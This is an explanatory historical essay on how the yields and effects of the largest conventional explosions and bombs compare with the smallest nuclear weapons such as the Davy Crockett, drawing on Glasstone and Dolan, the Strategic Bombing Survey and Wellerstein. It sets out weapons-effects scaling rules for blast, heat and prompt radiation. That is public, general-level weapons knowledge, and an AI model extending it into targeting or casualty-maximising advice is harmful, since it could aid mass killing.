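# The overlap in destructive power between the largest conventional and the smallest nuclear weapons

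## How explosions are compared: yield, blast, heat and radiation

The smallest nuclear weapons and the largest conventional weapons overlap in explosive power. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear projectile that the United States Army deployed in the 1960s, had a yield equal to 10 to 20 tons of TNT. The MOAB, a conventional bomb that the United States Air Force dropped in Afghanistan in 2017, has a yield of about 11 tons. Governments nonetheless treat the MOAB as a very large conventional bomb, while firing a Davy Crockett would have started a nuclear war. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon of any yield in war since August 1945. Yield is only a partial measure of a weapon's effects, so comparing yields cannot settle whether this difference in treatment rests on physics or on a lasting convention.

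### The ton of TNT

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, stated as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *what affects effects* gives the example of Trinity, the first nuclear test, held in New Mexico in July 1945. Trinity's yield was 21 kilotons, which means that 21,000 tons of TNT would have released a similar amount of energy. Two months before the test, the Trinity physicists exploded about 100 tons of TNT at the site to calibrate their instruments.

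The ton in this sense is a unit of energy, equal by convention to 4.184 gigajoules (a billion calories), and a kiloton is a thousand times that. Physicists needed a convention because the energy released by real TNT varies. Published values run from about 2,700 to 6,700 joules per gram, depending partly on how much of the carbon left over from the explosion burns in the surrounding air.

Explosions that release the same amount of energy can do different amounts of damage. The speed of the release matters: a kilogram of dry wood releases roughly four times as much energy when it burns as a kilogram of TNT does when it explodes, but TNT shatters walls because it releases its energy in a fraction of a millisecond. The form of the energy also matters, since pressure, heat and nuclear radiation injure people and damage buildings in different ways. Bombs that set a city's wooden buildings on fire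 can do damage far out of proportion to their yield. Los Alamos lists the height of the burst, the distance of the target, the terrain and the weather among the other factors that change the damage a given yield will do.

### What a nuclear explosion gives off

A chemical explosive rearranges the bonds between atoms, producing gas at a few thousand degrees that expands violently and pushes the air ahead of it. Nearly all of the energy goes into pushing the air.

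A fission weapon gets its energy by splitting atomic nuclei. The complete fission of about 57 grams of uranium or plutonium releases a kiloton, some 17 million times the energy of the same weight of TNT. This concentrated energy heats the weapon's material to tens of millions of degrees, and the material emits most of its energy as X-rays before it expands very far. Near the ground, the air within a few meters absorbs the X-rays and becomes a fireball. The fireball produces a blast wave as it expands and radiates a large part of the energy as light and heat. Fission also releases neutrons and gamma rays, which chemical explosions do not produce.

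Blast is the effect that conventional and nuclear explosions share. Engineers usually measure it by its overpressure, the rise in air pressure above normal. Normal pressure at sea level is 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi), and an overpressure of 5 psi is enough to wreck an ordinary wooden house. A strong wind follows the front of the blast wave and throws debris and people about.

The heat, or thermal radiation, travels at the speed of light, so it arrives before the blast. It blinds, burns exposed skin and sets fire to clothing and buildings. Prompt radiation is the neutrons and gamma rays released within about the first minute, and a large enough dose causes radiation sickness and death. Fallout comes later, when bomb debris and dirt swept into the air by the explosion settle back to earth. A burst close to the ground produces much more fallout than one high above. Fallout near the site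 can be deadly, but its radioactivity decays rapidly.

*The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), the standard American handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, gives the usual division of energy for a fission weapon that bursts in the lower atmosphere. About 50 percent goes into blast, 35 percent into thermal radiation, 5 percent into prompt radiation and 10 percent into the residual radiation of the fission products, which makes fallout hazardous. These shares vary with yield and the location of the burst, and designers can change them. For an enhanced-radiation warhead, or neutron bomb, the Federation of American Scientists gives approximate shares of 30 percent blast, 20 percent heat, 45 percent prompt radiation and 5 percent residual radiation.

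Prompt radiation accounts for only 5 percent of the energy of an ordinary fission weapon, but it can kill while delivering very little energy to the body. A dose of about 4.5 joules per kilogram of body weight kills roughly half of the people who receive it without medical care, though the same energy delivered as heat would warm the body by only about a thousandth of a degree.

### How far each effect reaches

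The reach of a blast wave grows much more slowly than the yield. The rule is

R = R1 × W^(1/3)

where W is the yield in kilotons, R1 is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces some chosen overpressure, and R is the distance at which the explosion in question produces the same overpressure. The cube root comes from geometry. The energy of the blast spreads through a volume of air, and the overpressure depends on how much energy there is for each cubic meter. A volume grows with the cube of its radius, so doubling the radius at which a house collapses takes eight times the energy.

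A thousandfold cut in yield reduces the blast radius only tenfold. A 20-ton weapon produces the same overpressure at 100 meters as a 20-kiloton weapon does at 1,000 meters, provided that the height of the burst is also tenfold lower. The area of damage falls a hundredfold, so a thousand 20-ton explosions would wreck ten times as much ground as one 20-kiloton explosion if their damage areas did not overlap. Many small bombs use their energy more efficiently than one large bomb, which wastes much of its energy by hitting the center far harder than is needed to destroy it.

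The duration of the blast also scales with the cube root of the yield. At the distance where each weapon produces 5 psi, the pressure from the 20-ton weapon lasts about a tenth as long as that from the 20-kiloton weapon. Equal overpressure therefore does not always cause equal damage. Some targets, such as windows, break almost at once under either, but heavy vehicles and large structures that a long push would overturn may survive a short one.

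Heat and prompt radiation scale differently from blast, and the difference matters a good deal for very small weapons. In clear air, heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so its reach is proportional to the square root of the yield. A thousandfold cut in yield, which shortens the blast radius tenfold, shortens the reach of a given dose of heat about thirtyfold. The range of prompt radiation changes much less with yield, because air absorbs neutrons and gamma rays strongly and every few hundred meters of it removes the same fraction of what is left. The same thousandfold cut shortens the lethal range of radiation by much less than ten times. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* puts the effective limit of prompt radiation near sea level at several kilometers.

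The weapons used at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had yields of roughly 15 and 20 kilotons, and the lethal range of their prompt radiation lay inside the zone of severe blast and heat. People close enough to receive a lethal dose were therefore more likely to die from the blast or heat, although radiation sickness was still common among survivors. At a yield of a few tens of tons, however, a lethal dose of radiation reaches beyond the zone of severe blast damage. In this respect, the smallest nuclear weapons are less like conventional bombs than larger nuclear weapons are, even though their yields are closer to those of conventional bombs.

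### Minor Scale: nuclear blast without a nuclear weapon

Enough chemical explosive can reproduce the blast of a nuclear weapon, as the United States showed in a series of tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but the armed forces still wanted to know how their equipment would withstand one. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for such questions, therefore detonated large piles of conventional explosive at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a few miles from the site of the Trinity test. *Misty Castle* (2023), from the White Sands Missile Range Museum, is the fullest popular account of the series.

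The agency fired the third test of the series, Minor Scale, on 27 June 1985. Evinrude (1986), the officer in charge, described the arrangements in *Minor Scale Event, Test Execution Report*. Workers filled a fiberglass dome, 44 feet in radius, with 4,744 tons of ANFO, a cheap mix of ammonium nitrate fertilizer and fuel oil used for blasting in quarries. The plan was to load 4,880 tons, but filling slowed near the top and the managers stopped early to stay on schedule. The dome then cracked in two places and spilled about 220 tons onto the ground, where the crew left it. The spill caused distortions in the blast that high-speed cameras recorded. The explosion dug a crater 345 feet across and 80 feet deep, about twice the depth that simulations predicted.

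The explosive weighed 4,744 tons and released as much energy as about 4 kilotons of TNT. Its airblast matched that of an 8-kiloton nuclear weapon.

The charge's TNT equivalent is lower than its weight because a ton of ANFO is weaker than a ton of TNT. Evinrude's report equates roughly 4,800 tons of ANFO with 4,000 tons of TNT. According to Glasstone and Dolan, TNT puts nearly all of its energy into blast, whereas a nuclear weapon puts about half into blast and releases the rest as heat and radiation. A chemical charge equivalent to 4 kilotons of TNT can therefore simulate the blast of an 8-kiloton nuclear weapon.

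The same correction applies only tentatively to the smallest nuclear weapons, because their energy may be divided differently. If the division is the same, a 20-ton Davy Crockett produces about as much blast as 10 tons of TNT, slightly less than the MOAB. Comparing the two by yield alone overstates the nuclear weapon's relative blast and leaves out its radiation.

In May 1987 the Defense Nuclear Agency fired 4,685 tons of ANFO in a test named Misty Picture. *Misty picture event, test execution report* gives the airblast as that of an 8-kiloton nuclear device, the same as for Minor Scale.

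The explosive did not produce the other effects, so the engineers simulated what they could separately. For heat, they set up rows of nozzles that sprayed aluminum powder and liquid oxygen into the air, where the mixture burned in flames about two meters wide and six meters high. Evinrude records seven such units, placed where the overpressure would range from 12 psi down to 3.4 psi, so that selected equipment would be exposed to both heat and blast. The engineers also had to simulate the "precursor," the part of a nuclear blast wave that runs ahead along the surface. It forms because the weapon's flash heats the ground and the air just above it, and a blast wave travels faster through hot air. The ANFO gave no such flash, so the engineers laid out long bags of helium, because a shock wave also travels faster through helium than through air.

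Neither the burning aluminum nor the helium produced neutrons, gamma rays or fallout, but these were not needed for the test's objectives. Minor Scale reproduced the blast of a nuclear weapon well enough to test vehicles and shelters against it, but it reproduced the heat only in a few chosen spots.

### Lines drawn by kind and lines drawn by amount

Canada, West Germany, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom took part in Minor Scale, a test of conventional explosives that produced more than half the blast of the Hiroshima bomb by the usual estimates. The test was lawful because the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only nuclear explosions. Firing a Davy Crockett nuclear weapon in the same desert would have broken the treaty, even though its blast was perhaps one four-hundredth of Minor Scale's.

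The treaty sets a categorical line, which is a limit defined by the kind of thing or act, whatever its amount. Examples are "no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere" and "no nuclear weapons." A quantitative threshold is a limit defined by a number on a continuous scale, such as "nothing above 5 kilotons." A ban on all explosions above one kiloton, chemical or nuclear, would have reversed the treaty's effect by stopping Minor Scale and allowing the Davy Crockett.

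Enforcing a yield threshold requires measuring the yield, which is difficult. At the Trinity test, the physicist Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed him ten miles away. From the distance they moved, he estimated the yield at 10 kilotons, about half the figure Los Alamos now gives. Modern methods are much better, but estimates for the Hiroshima bomb still range from about 12 to 18 kilotons. Fresh fission products in the air, by contrast, are strong evidence that an explosion was nuclear, even if its yield is disputed, although an underground test may release none.

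A firebreak is a strip of land that foresters clear so that a fire has nothing to burn. Strategists borrowed the word for the gap in practice and expectation between conventional war and any use of nuclear weapons. Unlike a categorical line, which is a rule that a government can simply write down, the firebreak exists only as long as armies stop at it and expect their enemies to stop there too.

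## Chemical explosions and fire raids on the scale of an atomic bomb, 1917–1947

On the morning of 6 December 1917, a chemical explosion of about 2.9 kilotons wrecked much of Halifax, Nova Scotia. The French cargo ship Mont-Blanc had collided at low speed with another ship in the harbor. It was carrying TNT, picric acid, guncotton and the fuel benzol to the war in Europe. Barrels of benzol broke open on deck, sparks lit the vapor, and about twenty minutes later the fire set off the cargo. The blast flattened nearly every building within half a mile and destroyed or badly damaged some 12,000 buildings in all. At least 1,782 people died, about 3 percent of the population of Halifax and neighboring Dartmouth. Hundreds of people watching the burning ship from their windows lost their sight when the glass broke. Overturned stoves and lamps then started fires across the city, as they later did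 at Hiroshima.

The yield was about a fifth of the Hiroshima bomb's, but the difference in blast was smaller. With the correction used for Minor Scale, the blast was equivalent to that of a nuclear weapon of nearly 6 kilotons.

The Royal Navy deliberately set off a slightly larger explosion, of about 3.2 kilotons, on 18 April 1947. Britain occupied the German island of Heligoland after the war and wanted to destroy its submarine bunker and tunnels so that Germany could never again use the island as a naval base. Engineers filled the tunnels with about 7,400 tons of surplus ammunition, including about 4,000 torpedo warheads, nearly 9,000 depth charges and more than 91,000 shells, and detonated it from a ship 17 kilometers away. The explosion blew away the southern tip of the island, but the rest survived, along with an anti-aircraft tower that is now the lighthouse.

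Neither explosion could have served as a weapon, because the explosives were too heavy to deliver. The Mont-Blanc's cargo filled a ship and went off by accident. On undefended Heligoland, the engineers took so long to stack the charge that they missed their first deadline. A B-29, the American heavy bomber that attacked Japan, could carry about 10 tons, more than enough for the Hiroshima bomb, which weighed less than 5 tons. Lifting 2,900 tons of TNT would have taken about 290 B-29s, and their crews could not have exploded it all in one place at one moment.

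### The heaviest bombs of the war

The British Grand Slam, designed by the engineer Barnes Wallis, was the heaviest bomb dropped in the Second World War. The Royal Air Force first used it in March 1945. It weighed 22,000 pounds (10 metric tons), including 9,500 pounds (4.3 metric tons) of Torpex, a mixture of TNT, the explosive RDX and powdered aluminum that is about 50 percent more powerful than TNT. Its yield was equivalent to about 6.6 tons of TNT, less than a two-thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

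Less than half of the Grand Slam's weight was explosive, because the bomb needed a strong casing to penetrate the ground before exploding. The shock through the earth could bring down a structure that a surface blast would have left standing. The Royal Air Force dropped 42 Grand Slams, mostly on bridges, viaducts and concrete shelters for German submarines. The Tallboy, an earlier Wallis bomb of 12,000 pounds, held 5,200 pounds of Torpex, equivalent to about 3.5 tons of TNT. For attacks on cities, the British used thin-cased "blockbusters," which were about three-quarters explosive by weight.

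American engineers began work in 1944 on the T-12, a larger bomb of Wallis's type that entered service in 1949. It weighed 44,000 pounds and had a yield of about 9.4 tons, just below the Davy Crockett's. Conventional bombs had almost reached the Davy Crockett's yield before that weapon existed, so the overlap came more from later reductions in the size of nuclear weapons than from growth in conventional bombs.

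The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up in 1944 to study what bombing had achieved, compared the effects of a bomb of this size with those of an atomic bomb on a real city. Its investigators went to Japan after the surrender and issued reports in June and July 1946. The June report is available online as Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. At Nagasaki, the investigators found structural damage to brick buildings out to an average of 6,000 feet. They calculated that a hypothetical 10-ton blast bomb would cause the same damage out to about 400 feet, so the atomic bomb affected 225 times the area.

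Because the atomic bombs burst high above Hiroshima and Nagasaki, neither produced as high a peak pressure anywhere on the ground as a 100-pound bomb exploding at ground level produces within about 18 feet. But the pressure from the atomic bombs lasted about a second and pushed whole buildings over, while an ordinary bomb tends to punch holes in walls.

### The Tokyo raid beside Hiroshima and Nagasaki

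Air forces came closest to matching the destruction caused by an atomic bomb when they dropped large numbers of very small bombs. From November 1944, American B-29s attacked Japanese aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and on average less than a tenth of their bombs fell in the target areas. General Curtis LeMay, who took command of the force in January 1945, had his crews fly at night at about 7,000 feet and drop incendiaries on whole districts. He also removed most of the guns so that the aircraft could carry more bombs.

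He sent 334 B-29s to Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March. The 279 that bombed the city dropped 1,667 tons, mostly incendiaries filled with jellied gasoline or oil, and burned nearly 16 square miles of its most crowded districts. About a million people lost their homes.

The Survey counted 83,600 killed and missing in its June 1946 report and 87,793 elsewhere, while the Tokyo Fire Department estimated 97,000. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* (2016) argues for a figure nearer 200,000, citing the extremely crowded districts, the fierce wind and the reasons officials on both sides had to keep the number low. No count supports that figure, and it would mean that the Survey's total of about 330,000 dead in the whole air war against Japan, including the atomic bombings, was far too low.

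The atomic death tolls are at least as uncertain. The bombs destroyed the offices and killed the people who would have counted the dead, and many of the injured died weeks later. UCLA's *Children of the Atomic Bomb*, an American physician's memoir, concludes that the true numbers will never be known. In *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) gives wide ranges for all three cities. The table lists these ranges beside the Survey's figures.

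| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Nagasaki, 9 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 279 | 1 | 1 |
| Bombs | 1,667 tons, mostly incendiaries | One, about 15 kilotons | One, about 20 kilotons |
| Square miles destroyed (Survey) | 15.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing (Survey) | 83,600 | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Killed (Wellerstein) | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 90,000–160,000 | 39,000–80,000 |
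| Share of the city's people killed (Wellerstein) | Up to 2% | 26–46% | 15–30% |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed (Survey) | 5,300 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

The death tolls support the common statement that the Tokyo raid killed as many people as an atomic bomb, but the death rate in Tokyo was lower. The city had about 5 million inhabitants, and no more than about 7 percent of the 1.5 million living in the attacked districts died. People across the large area of the fire raid faced a moderate risk of death, compared with a very high risk in the smaller areas hit by the atomic bombs.

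Wellerstein separated the effect of the weapon from that of the city by estimating what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He took a map of Tokyo's population density in 1940, drew circles around a hypothetical detonation point and applied the death rates that American investigators had found at each distance in Hiroshima. The bomb would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the area the fire raid burned, and killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people. Moving the explosion one kilometer, to a denser district, raised the estimate to between 267,000 and 381,000. The method is rough because it assumes that Tokyo's buildings would have burned and fallen as Hiroshima's did, and that its people would have been as exposed as people in Hiroshima were at 8:15 on a summer morning. Even so, the estimated death toll is two to four times that of the fire raid, so considerable error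 would not reverse the comparison.

### How a mass fire kills

Hot air rises from a large fire, and fresh air rushes in along the ground to replace it, feeding the fire. When many fires start at once over a wide area and there is little natural wind, they can merge into a firestorm that draws in air from every side. This happened at Hiroshima, where a breeze of about 5 miles per hour gave way within two to three hours to an inward wind of 30 to 40 miles per hour, according to the June report in the Atomic Archive. The fire burned out a roughly circular area of 4.4 square miles.

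In Tokyo, by contrast, a strong wind was already blowing, at 28 miles per hour a mile from the fire. It drove a wall of flame across the city behind a mass of scorching gas, and most people could not outrun it. The Survey's investigators, quoted in *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*, listed extreme heat, lack of oxygen, carbon monoxide, drowning and trampling by crowds among the causes of death.

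Almost all the energy in such a fire comes from the city's buildings. The raid destroyed about 267,000 of them. If each contained 5 tons of wood, about 1.3 million tons burned. A ton of burning wood releases roughly four times the energy of a ton of TNT, so the fire released the equivalent of some 5,000 kilotons. The 1,667 tons of bombs could have supplied no more than about 17 kilotons even if they had been pure gasoline, which releases about ten times the energy of TNT. The figure of 5 tons is an assumption, but half as much wood would still have released more than a hundred times as much energy as the bombs.

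For this reason, the same weight of bombs could do very different amounts of damage. Two days after the Tokyo raid, LeMay's crews attacked Nagoya on a similar scale and burned only 2 square miles, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Deaths were not proportional to the area burned either. A raid on Yokohama, a city of 900,000, destroyed 47 percent of it in less than an hour and killed fewer than 5,000 people. By then the Japanese had learned to flee. They had also torn down 615,000 buildings to clear firebreaks. These failed to stop the fires because incendiaries fell on both sides, but they gave people a way out. Across 93 attacks on Japanese cities, the average number of dead and missing was 1,850.

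Yield is also an imperfect guide to the destruction caused by the atomic bombs. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, yet it destroyed less than half as much area and killed about half as many people. Hills shielded much of Nagasaki, and no firestorm formed there.

### How many bombers would have matched Hiroshima

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated the conventional bombing needed to do as much harm to Hiroshima as the atomic bomb did. Its July report gives 220 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which scatter metal to kill people in the open. Its June report gives the same total of 2,100 tons but only 210 aircraft. For Nagasaki, the July report gives 125 aircraft and the June report gives 120.

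A load of 2,100 tons can do as much damage as 15 kilotons because most of it would have started fires, and because many small bombs waste less energy than one large one. The United States already had a force of the size needed. A larger one had bombed Tokyo in March 1945, and in July American aircraft dropped 42,700 tons on Japan, about twenty times the load in the estimate.

The equivalence is more convincing for buildings than for people. The Survey's average for the 93 city attacks, scaled up to 2,100 tons, is a little over 3 square miles burned and about 3,400 people dead or missing. The area is not far short of Hiroshima's, but the deaths are about a twentieth. The staff added the fragmentation bombs to make up the difference, and they assumed conditions like those of 6 August, when most people had not taken shelter. Hiroshima's sirens had sounded the all-clear 45 minutes before the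 explosion, and people had stopped paying attention to aircraft that came in twos and threes. A fleet of 220 bombers would have been heard and tracked from far away, so it is unlikely to have found a city in that state.

### One more step, or a new kind of weapon

Many planners of the fire raids had little reason to see the atomic bomb as a break with what they were doing, because they had been destroying cities since March and the bomb did the same with fewer aircraft. The official Air Force history *Hitting Home* describes the campaign as a progression from daytime precision bombing to nighttime incendiary bombing and finally to atomic bombs. Wellerstein accepts that the philosophy of bombing was not new, but notes that the planners of the atomic attacks put more weight on the terror that such a spectacle would cause.

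The Survey's staff supported both views. In a June 1946 report held by the Atomic Archive, they tried to dispel any idea that the bomb was supernatural, writing that it worked through heat, blast and radiation and that "no other more mysterious or immeasurable forces acted." They described the blast as essentially that of a large conventional bomb on a much greater scale. Survivors did not realize at first that the weapon was new, and people on the edge of Nagasaki thought an ordinary bomb had hit them directly. In July, however, the staff called the bomb a "radically new weapon of destruction."

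Two things supported the second description. First, one aircraft with one bomb could now do what had taken hundreds, so a lone plane might destroy a city, and people could not rely on sirens or shelters to give them time to protect themselves. Second, unlike any fire raid, the bomb released radiation that killed people who had survived the blast and fire. Doctors saw patients who seemed well for one to four weeks and then lost their appetite, ran fevers of up to 105 degrees Fahrenheit and lost their hair as their white blood cells disappeared. The Survey's June report put the average lethal reach of the rays at 3,000 feet.

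The public was slow to learn about the sickness. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* recounts how American occupation authorities censored Japanese reporting, confiscated film of the victims and stood by official denials of the harm done by radiation. They did release pictures of the mushroom clouds and the flattened cities. Misgivings about the atomic bombings still grew in the United States. Critics included Navy Secretary James Forrestal, General Dwight Eisenhower and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, while former Secretary of War Henry Stimson led the defense of the bombings. Soon after the war, Americans were already judging the fire raids by a different standard. The raids had killed more people in total but never became a major subject of American self-criticism.

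The philosopher A. C. Grayling later argued that this difference exists mostly in onlookers' minds, since people burned or buried in Hamburg and Dresden suffered no less than the victims of an atomic bomb. He made an exception for survivors of radiation, who feared for their own health and their children's. Wellerstein doubts that the choice of weapon matters much morally, because he considers the deliberate killing of civilians the central wrong, whether by fire, neutrons or gas.

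### How the restraint on bombing cities gave way

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring powers to promise not to bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. German aircraft still bombed Warsaw heavily that month, and in China, Japan was already firebombing Chongqing. Germany and the western Allies largely kept the promise toward each other until the following spring, and British crews dropped leaflets over German cities.

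On 14 May 1940 German bombers burned the center of Rotterdam. The next day the British cabinet allowed attacks on industry and railways in the Ruhr, where factories stood among houses. In August German crews bombed London, probably by mistake, and the British replied with a raid on Berlin. By September Germany was bombing London nightly.

Poor aim led Britain to widen its targets further. Its bombers flew at night because German fighters shot down too many of them by day, and an official study in August 1941 found that only one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Cities were easier to find than factories, and in February 1942 the Air Ministry directed the bomber force to concentrate on the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. In July 1943 British raids on Hamburg started a firestorm, and roughly 40,000 people died there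 in about a week.

American commanders concentrated on military and industrial targets until 1944, when they joined the British in the wholesale bombing of German cities. LeMay's fire raids on Japan followed in March 1945, and by August American bombers had attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed about 40 percent of their built-up area. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* finds no discernible wave of protest in the United States or Europe against these raids.

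The rule was worded as an absolute, but applying it required judgments of degree. Commanders had to decide how close to a factory people could live before bombing it counted as attacking them, and how far from its target a bomb could fall and still count as a miss. Each new answer differed only slightly from the last, and each side could cite the other's latest raid as justification. Not every restraint weakened during the war, since the powers fighting in Europe did not use their poison gas in battle.

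Commanders kept using the language of the old rule after they stopped following it. In his report on the Tokyo mission, LeMay stated that the object "was not to bomb indiscriminately civilian populations," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Before Hiroshima, the Firebombs Were Worse*. The Survey estimated that the area his crews attacked was 84.7 percent residential.

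## The Davy Crockett and other nuclear weapons below a kiloton, 1957–1971

In the late 1940s the atomic bomb was a weapon for destroying cities. The United States had few bombs, and only its largest aircraft could carry one. The Army wanted nuclear weapons it could fire at enemy troops, but even specialists doubted that this was possible. In *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare*, Reinhardt (1964) recalled that when he taught at the Army's staff college, Brigadier General Herbert Loper told him to show how the bomb might be used tactically, meaning against forces on or near a battlefield, but added that it was "not a tactical weapon."

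The Army's first nuclear weapon was a 280-millimeter cannon, which appeared in President Eisenhower's inaugural parade in 1953. It was enormous, and Reinhardt supposed its designers expected it to become obsolete quickly. The Air Force continued to receive most of the nuclear material. Frank Camm, who took charge of the Army's nuclear planning in 1957, said in *Interview with Frank Camm* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1987) that virtually all American nuclear weapons were bombs when he took charge.

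War games gave planners a reason to want smaller yields. Players who used nuclear weapons to defend an ally tended to devastate the ally's territory, and some proposed a new principle of war, that "it is much easier to annihilate our friends than our enemies." Permission to fire could take days, and in some games the attackers had by then reached densely populated areas, where the defenders could not use nuclear weapons without killing the people they were protecting.

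In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, announced a fission warhead small enough for front-line infantry. In January 1958 the Army started a project to turn it into a weapon, which by August it had named after the frontiersman Davy Crockett. According to *Project Management of the Davy Crockett Weapons System* (Weston, 1964), this was the first item that the Army Weapons Command put under a project manager, and it had the command's highest priority.

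The Army had very large ambitions for nuclear weapons at the time. It studied mounting the Davy Crockett on a "flying jeep" that could fold up its wheels and skim over the ground (Los Angeles Times, 1991). According to the military writer Peter Goetz, the Army at one point estimated that a long war with the Soviet Union would require 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield.

### A nuclear weapon for an infantry battalion

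The Davy Crockett was a recoilless gun, a light tube that vents some propellant gas backward so that it hardly recoils. The nuclear round, which some soldiers called the atomic watermelon, was 30 inches long and 11 inches across at its widest, and it weighed 76 pounds. It was too wide for the barrel, so it sat on the muzzle at the end of a piston. The usual crew of five was a commander, a gunner, an assistant gunner, a loader and a "computer," the soldier who worked out the range and direction. Three people could operate the gun if necessary.

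Two launchers fired the same round. The 120-millimeter M28 had a range of about 2 kilometers, and its crew could carry it in pieces on foot. The heavier 155-millimeter M29 had a range of about 4 kilometers. Both traveled on jeeps or armored carriers.

The Davy Crockett's warhead, the W54, weighed 23 kilograms and had a yield of 10 or 20 tons, depending on the version. It was the smallest and lightest nuclear weapon the United States ever deployed, according to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*. The Army acquired 2,100 Davy Crocketts for about $540 million in 1996 prices, excluding the warheads, and kept them in service from 1961 to 1971. They were meant mainly to stop Soviet troop formations in Europe, but units in South Korea also had them. Brookings' production start date of 1956 is too early, because the Army approved the design only in August 1958.

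The public knew little about the Davy Crockett's yield. Reinhardt noted in 1964 that Newsweek put it between 20 and 40 tons, while the Institute for Strategic Studies in London gave a much higher figure, in kilotons. He also quoted the deputy secretary of defense, who had recently told a veterans' convention that the typical tactical nuclear weapon had several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The term "tactical" described where the Army meant to use a weapon, regardless of its yield. The Army's Honest John rocket, for instance, could carry a 40-kiloton warhead, with 2,000 times the yield of the larger Davy Crockett round.

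### Little Feller and the W54's larger relatives

The United States tested W54 warheads from its stockpile twice in July 1962, at the Nevada Test Site. On 7 July, in Little Feller II, the testers hung a warhead from cables about three feet above the ground, and it exploded with a yield of 22 tons. On 17 July, in Little Feller I, a crew fired a complete Davy Crockett round from a 155-millimeter launcher during a simulated battle. The round exploded 1.7 miles away, about 20 feet above the ground, with a yield of 18 tons. Attorney General Robert Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor, a presidential adviser, watched the second test. It was the last atmospheric nuclear explosion at the site, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed a year later.

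The W54 had several related warheads, most of them more powerful. The Air Force used a version in the Falcon, a missile for fighters to fire at enemy bombers. Some sources give this version a yield of 250 tons. A declassified history of the warhead's development casts doubt on that figure, because it describes the Falcon and Davy Crockett warheads as identical except for the sensor that kept them safe before flight.

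The Special Atomic Demolition Munition (SADM) was a charge that one soldier could carry on his back and leave at a bridge, tunnel or mountain pass. It weighed between 58 and 70 pounds, depending on the model. Published estimates of its yield range from 10 tons to 1 kiloton, while former members of the teams that trained with it remember a choice between 100 and 200 tons. The United States deployed it at home and in Europe, South Korea and Guam from 1964 to 1989. A third related weapon, the W72, had a yield of about 600 tons. Between 1970 and 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission rebuilt 300 Falcon warheads to this design for the Walleye, a television-guided bomb, and the rebuilt warheads remained in service until 1979.

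The Army had a separate design, the W48, for its ordinary 155-millimeter howitzers. The Army acquired about 1,000 of these shells, according to Brookings' *W48 155-millimeter Nuclear Artillery Shell*, and the usual figure for their yield is 72 tons. American nuclear weapons therefore covered most of the range between 10 tons and a kiloton, with no obvious gap dividing them into different sorts of weapon.

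### How far blast and radiation reach

Carey Sublette (1997), in *Effects of Nuclear Explosions*, part of an online reference on nuclear weapons, gives approximate rules for the distances at which a nuclear explosion causes serious harm:

heat: r = Y^0.41

blast: r = Y^0.33

prompt radiation: r = Y^0.19

Here r is the radius in kilometers and Y is the yield divided by 2.5 kilotons. At 2.5 kilotons all three radii are one kilometer. The rule for heat gives the distance at which bare skin suffers third-degree burns. The rule for blast gives the distance at which the overpressure is 4.6 psi, just below the level that wrecks a wooden house. It assumes that the weapon bursts at the height that spreads the blast farthest.

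The rule for radiation gives the distance at which a person in the open receives 500 rem. The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and for gamma rays 100 rem corresponds to one joule absorbed per kilogram of body weight. According to Johnston's *Graphs of Nuclear Weapons Effects* (2002), 500 rem is slightly more than enough to kill half of those exposed, and 1,500 rem kills everyone.

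The table shows the results of Sublette's rules for a Davy Crockett, a one-kiloton weapon and the Hiroshima bomb. The last column is the area of the radiation circle divided by the area of the blast circle.

| Yield | Third-degree burns | Blast of 4.6 psi | Prompt dose of 500 rem | Radiation area ÷ blast area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tons | 140 m | 200 m | 400 m | 3.9 |
| 1 kiloton | 690 m | 740 m | 840 m | 1.3 |
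| 15 kilotons | 2,090 m | 1,810 m | 1,410 m | 0.6 |

At 15 kilotons, heat reaches farthest and radiation least far, but at 20 tons the order is reversed. About three-quarters of the area where a 20-ton weapon delivers a lethal dose of radiation lies outside the circle of severe blast. *Initial Nuclear Radiation*, a chapter of *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the same reversal between heat and radiation. At 20 kilotons, a person more than about 1¼ miles away would have no observable injury from prompt radiation but could still be seriously burned. At a few kilotons, prompt radiation has the greater range.

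### Why the radii part

Blast radius falls with the cube root of yield, so the 750-fold step down from 15 kilotons to 20 tons shortens it about ninefold. The same step shortens the lethal range of radiation only three and a half times, because air absorbs radiation so strongly. The prompt dose at a distance R from an explosion of yield W is roughly proportional to

W × e^(−R/λ) / R²

The R² represents spreading, as it does for heat, and the exponential term represents absorption. The length λ is the thickness of air that lets through about 37 percent of the radiation entering it.

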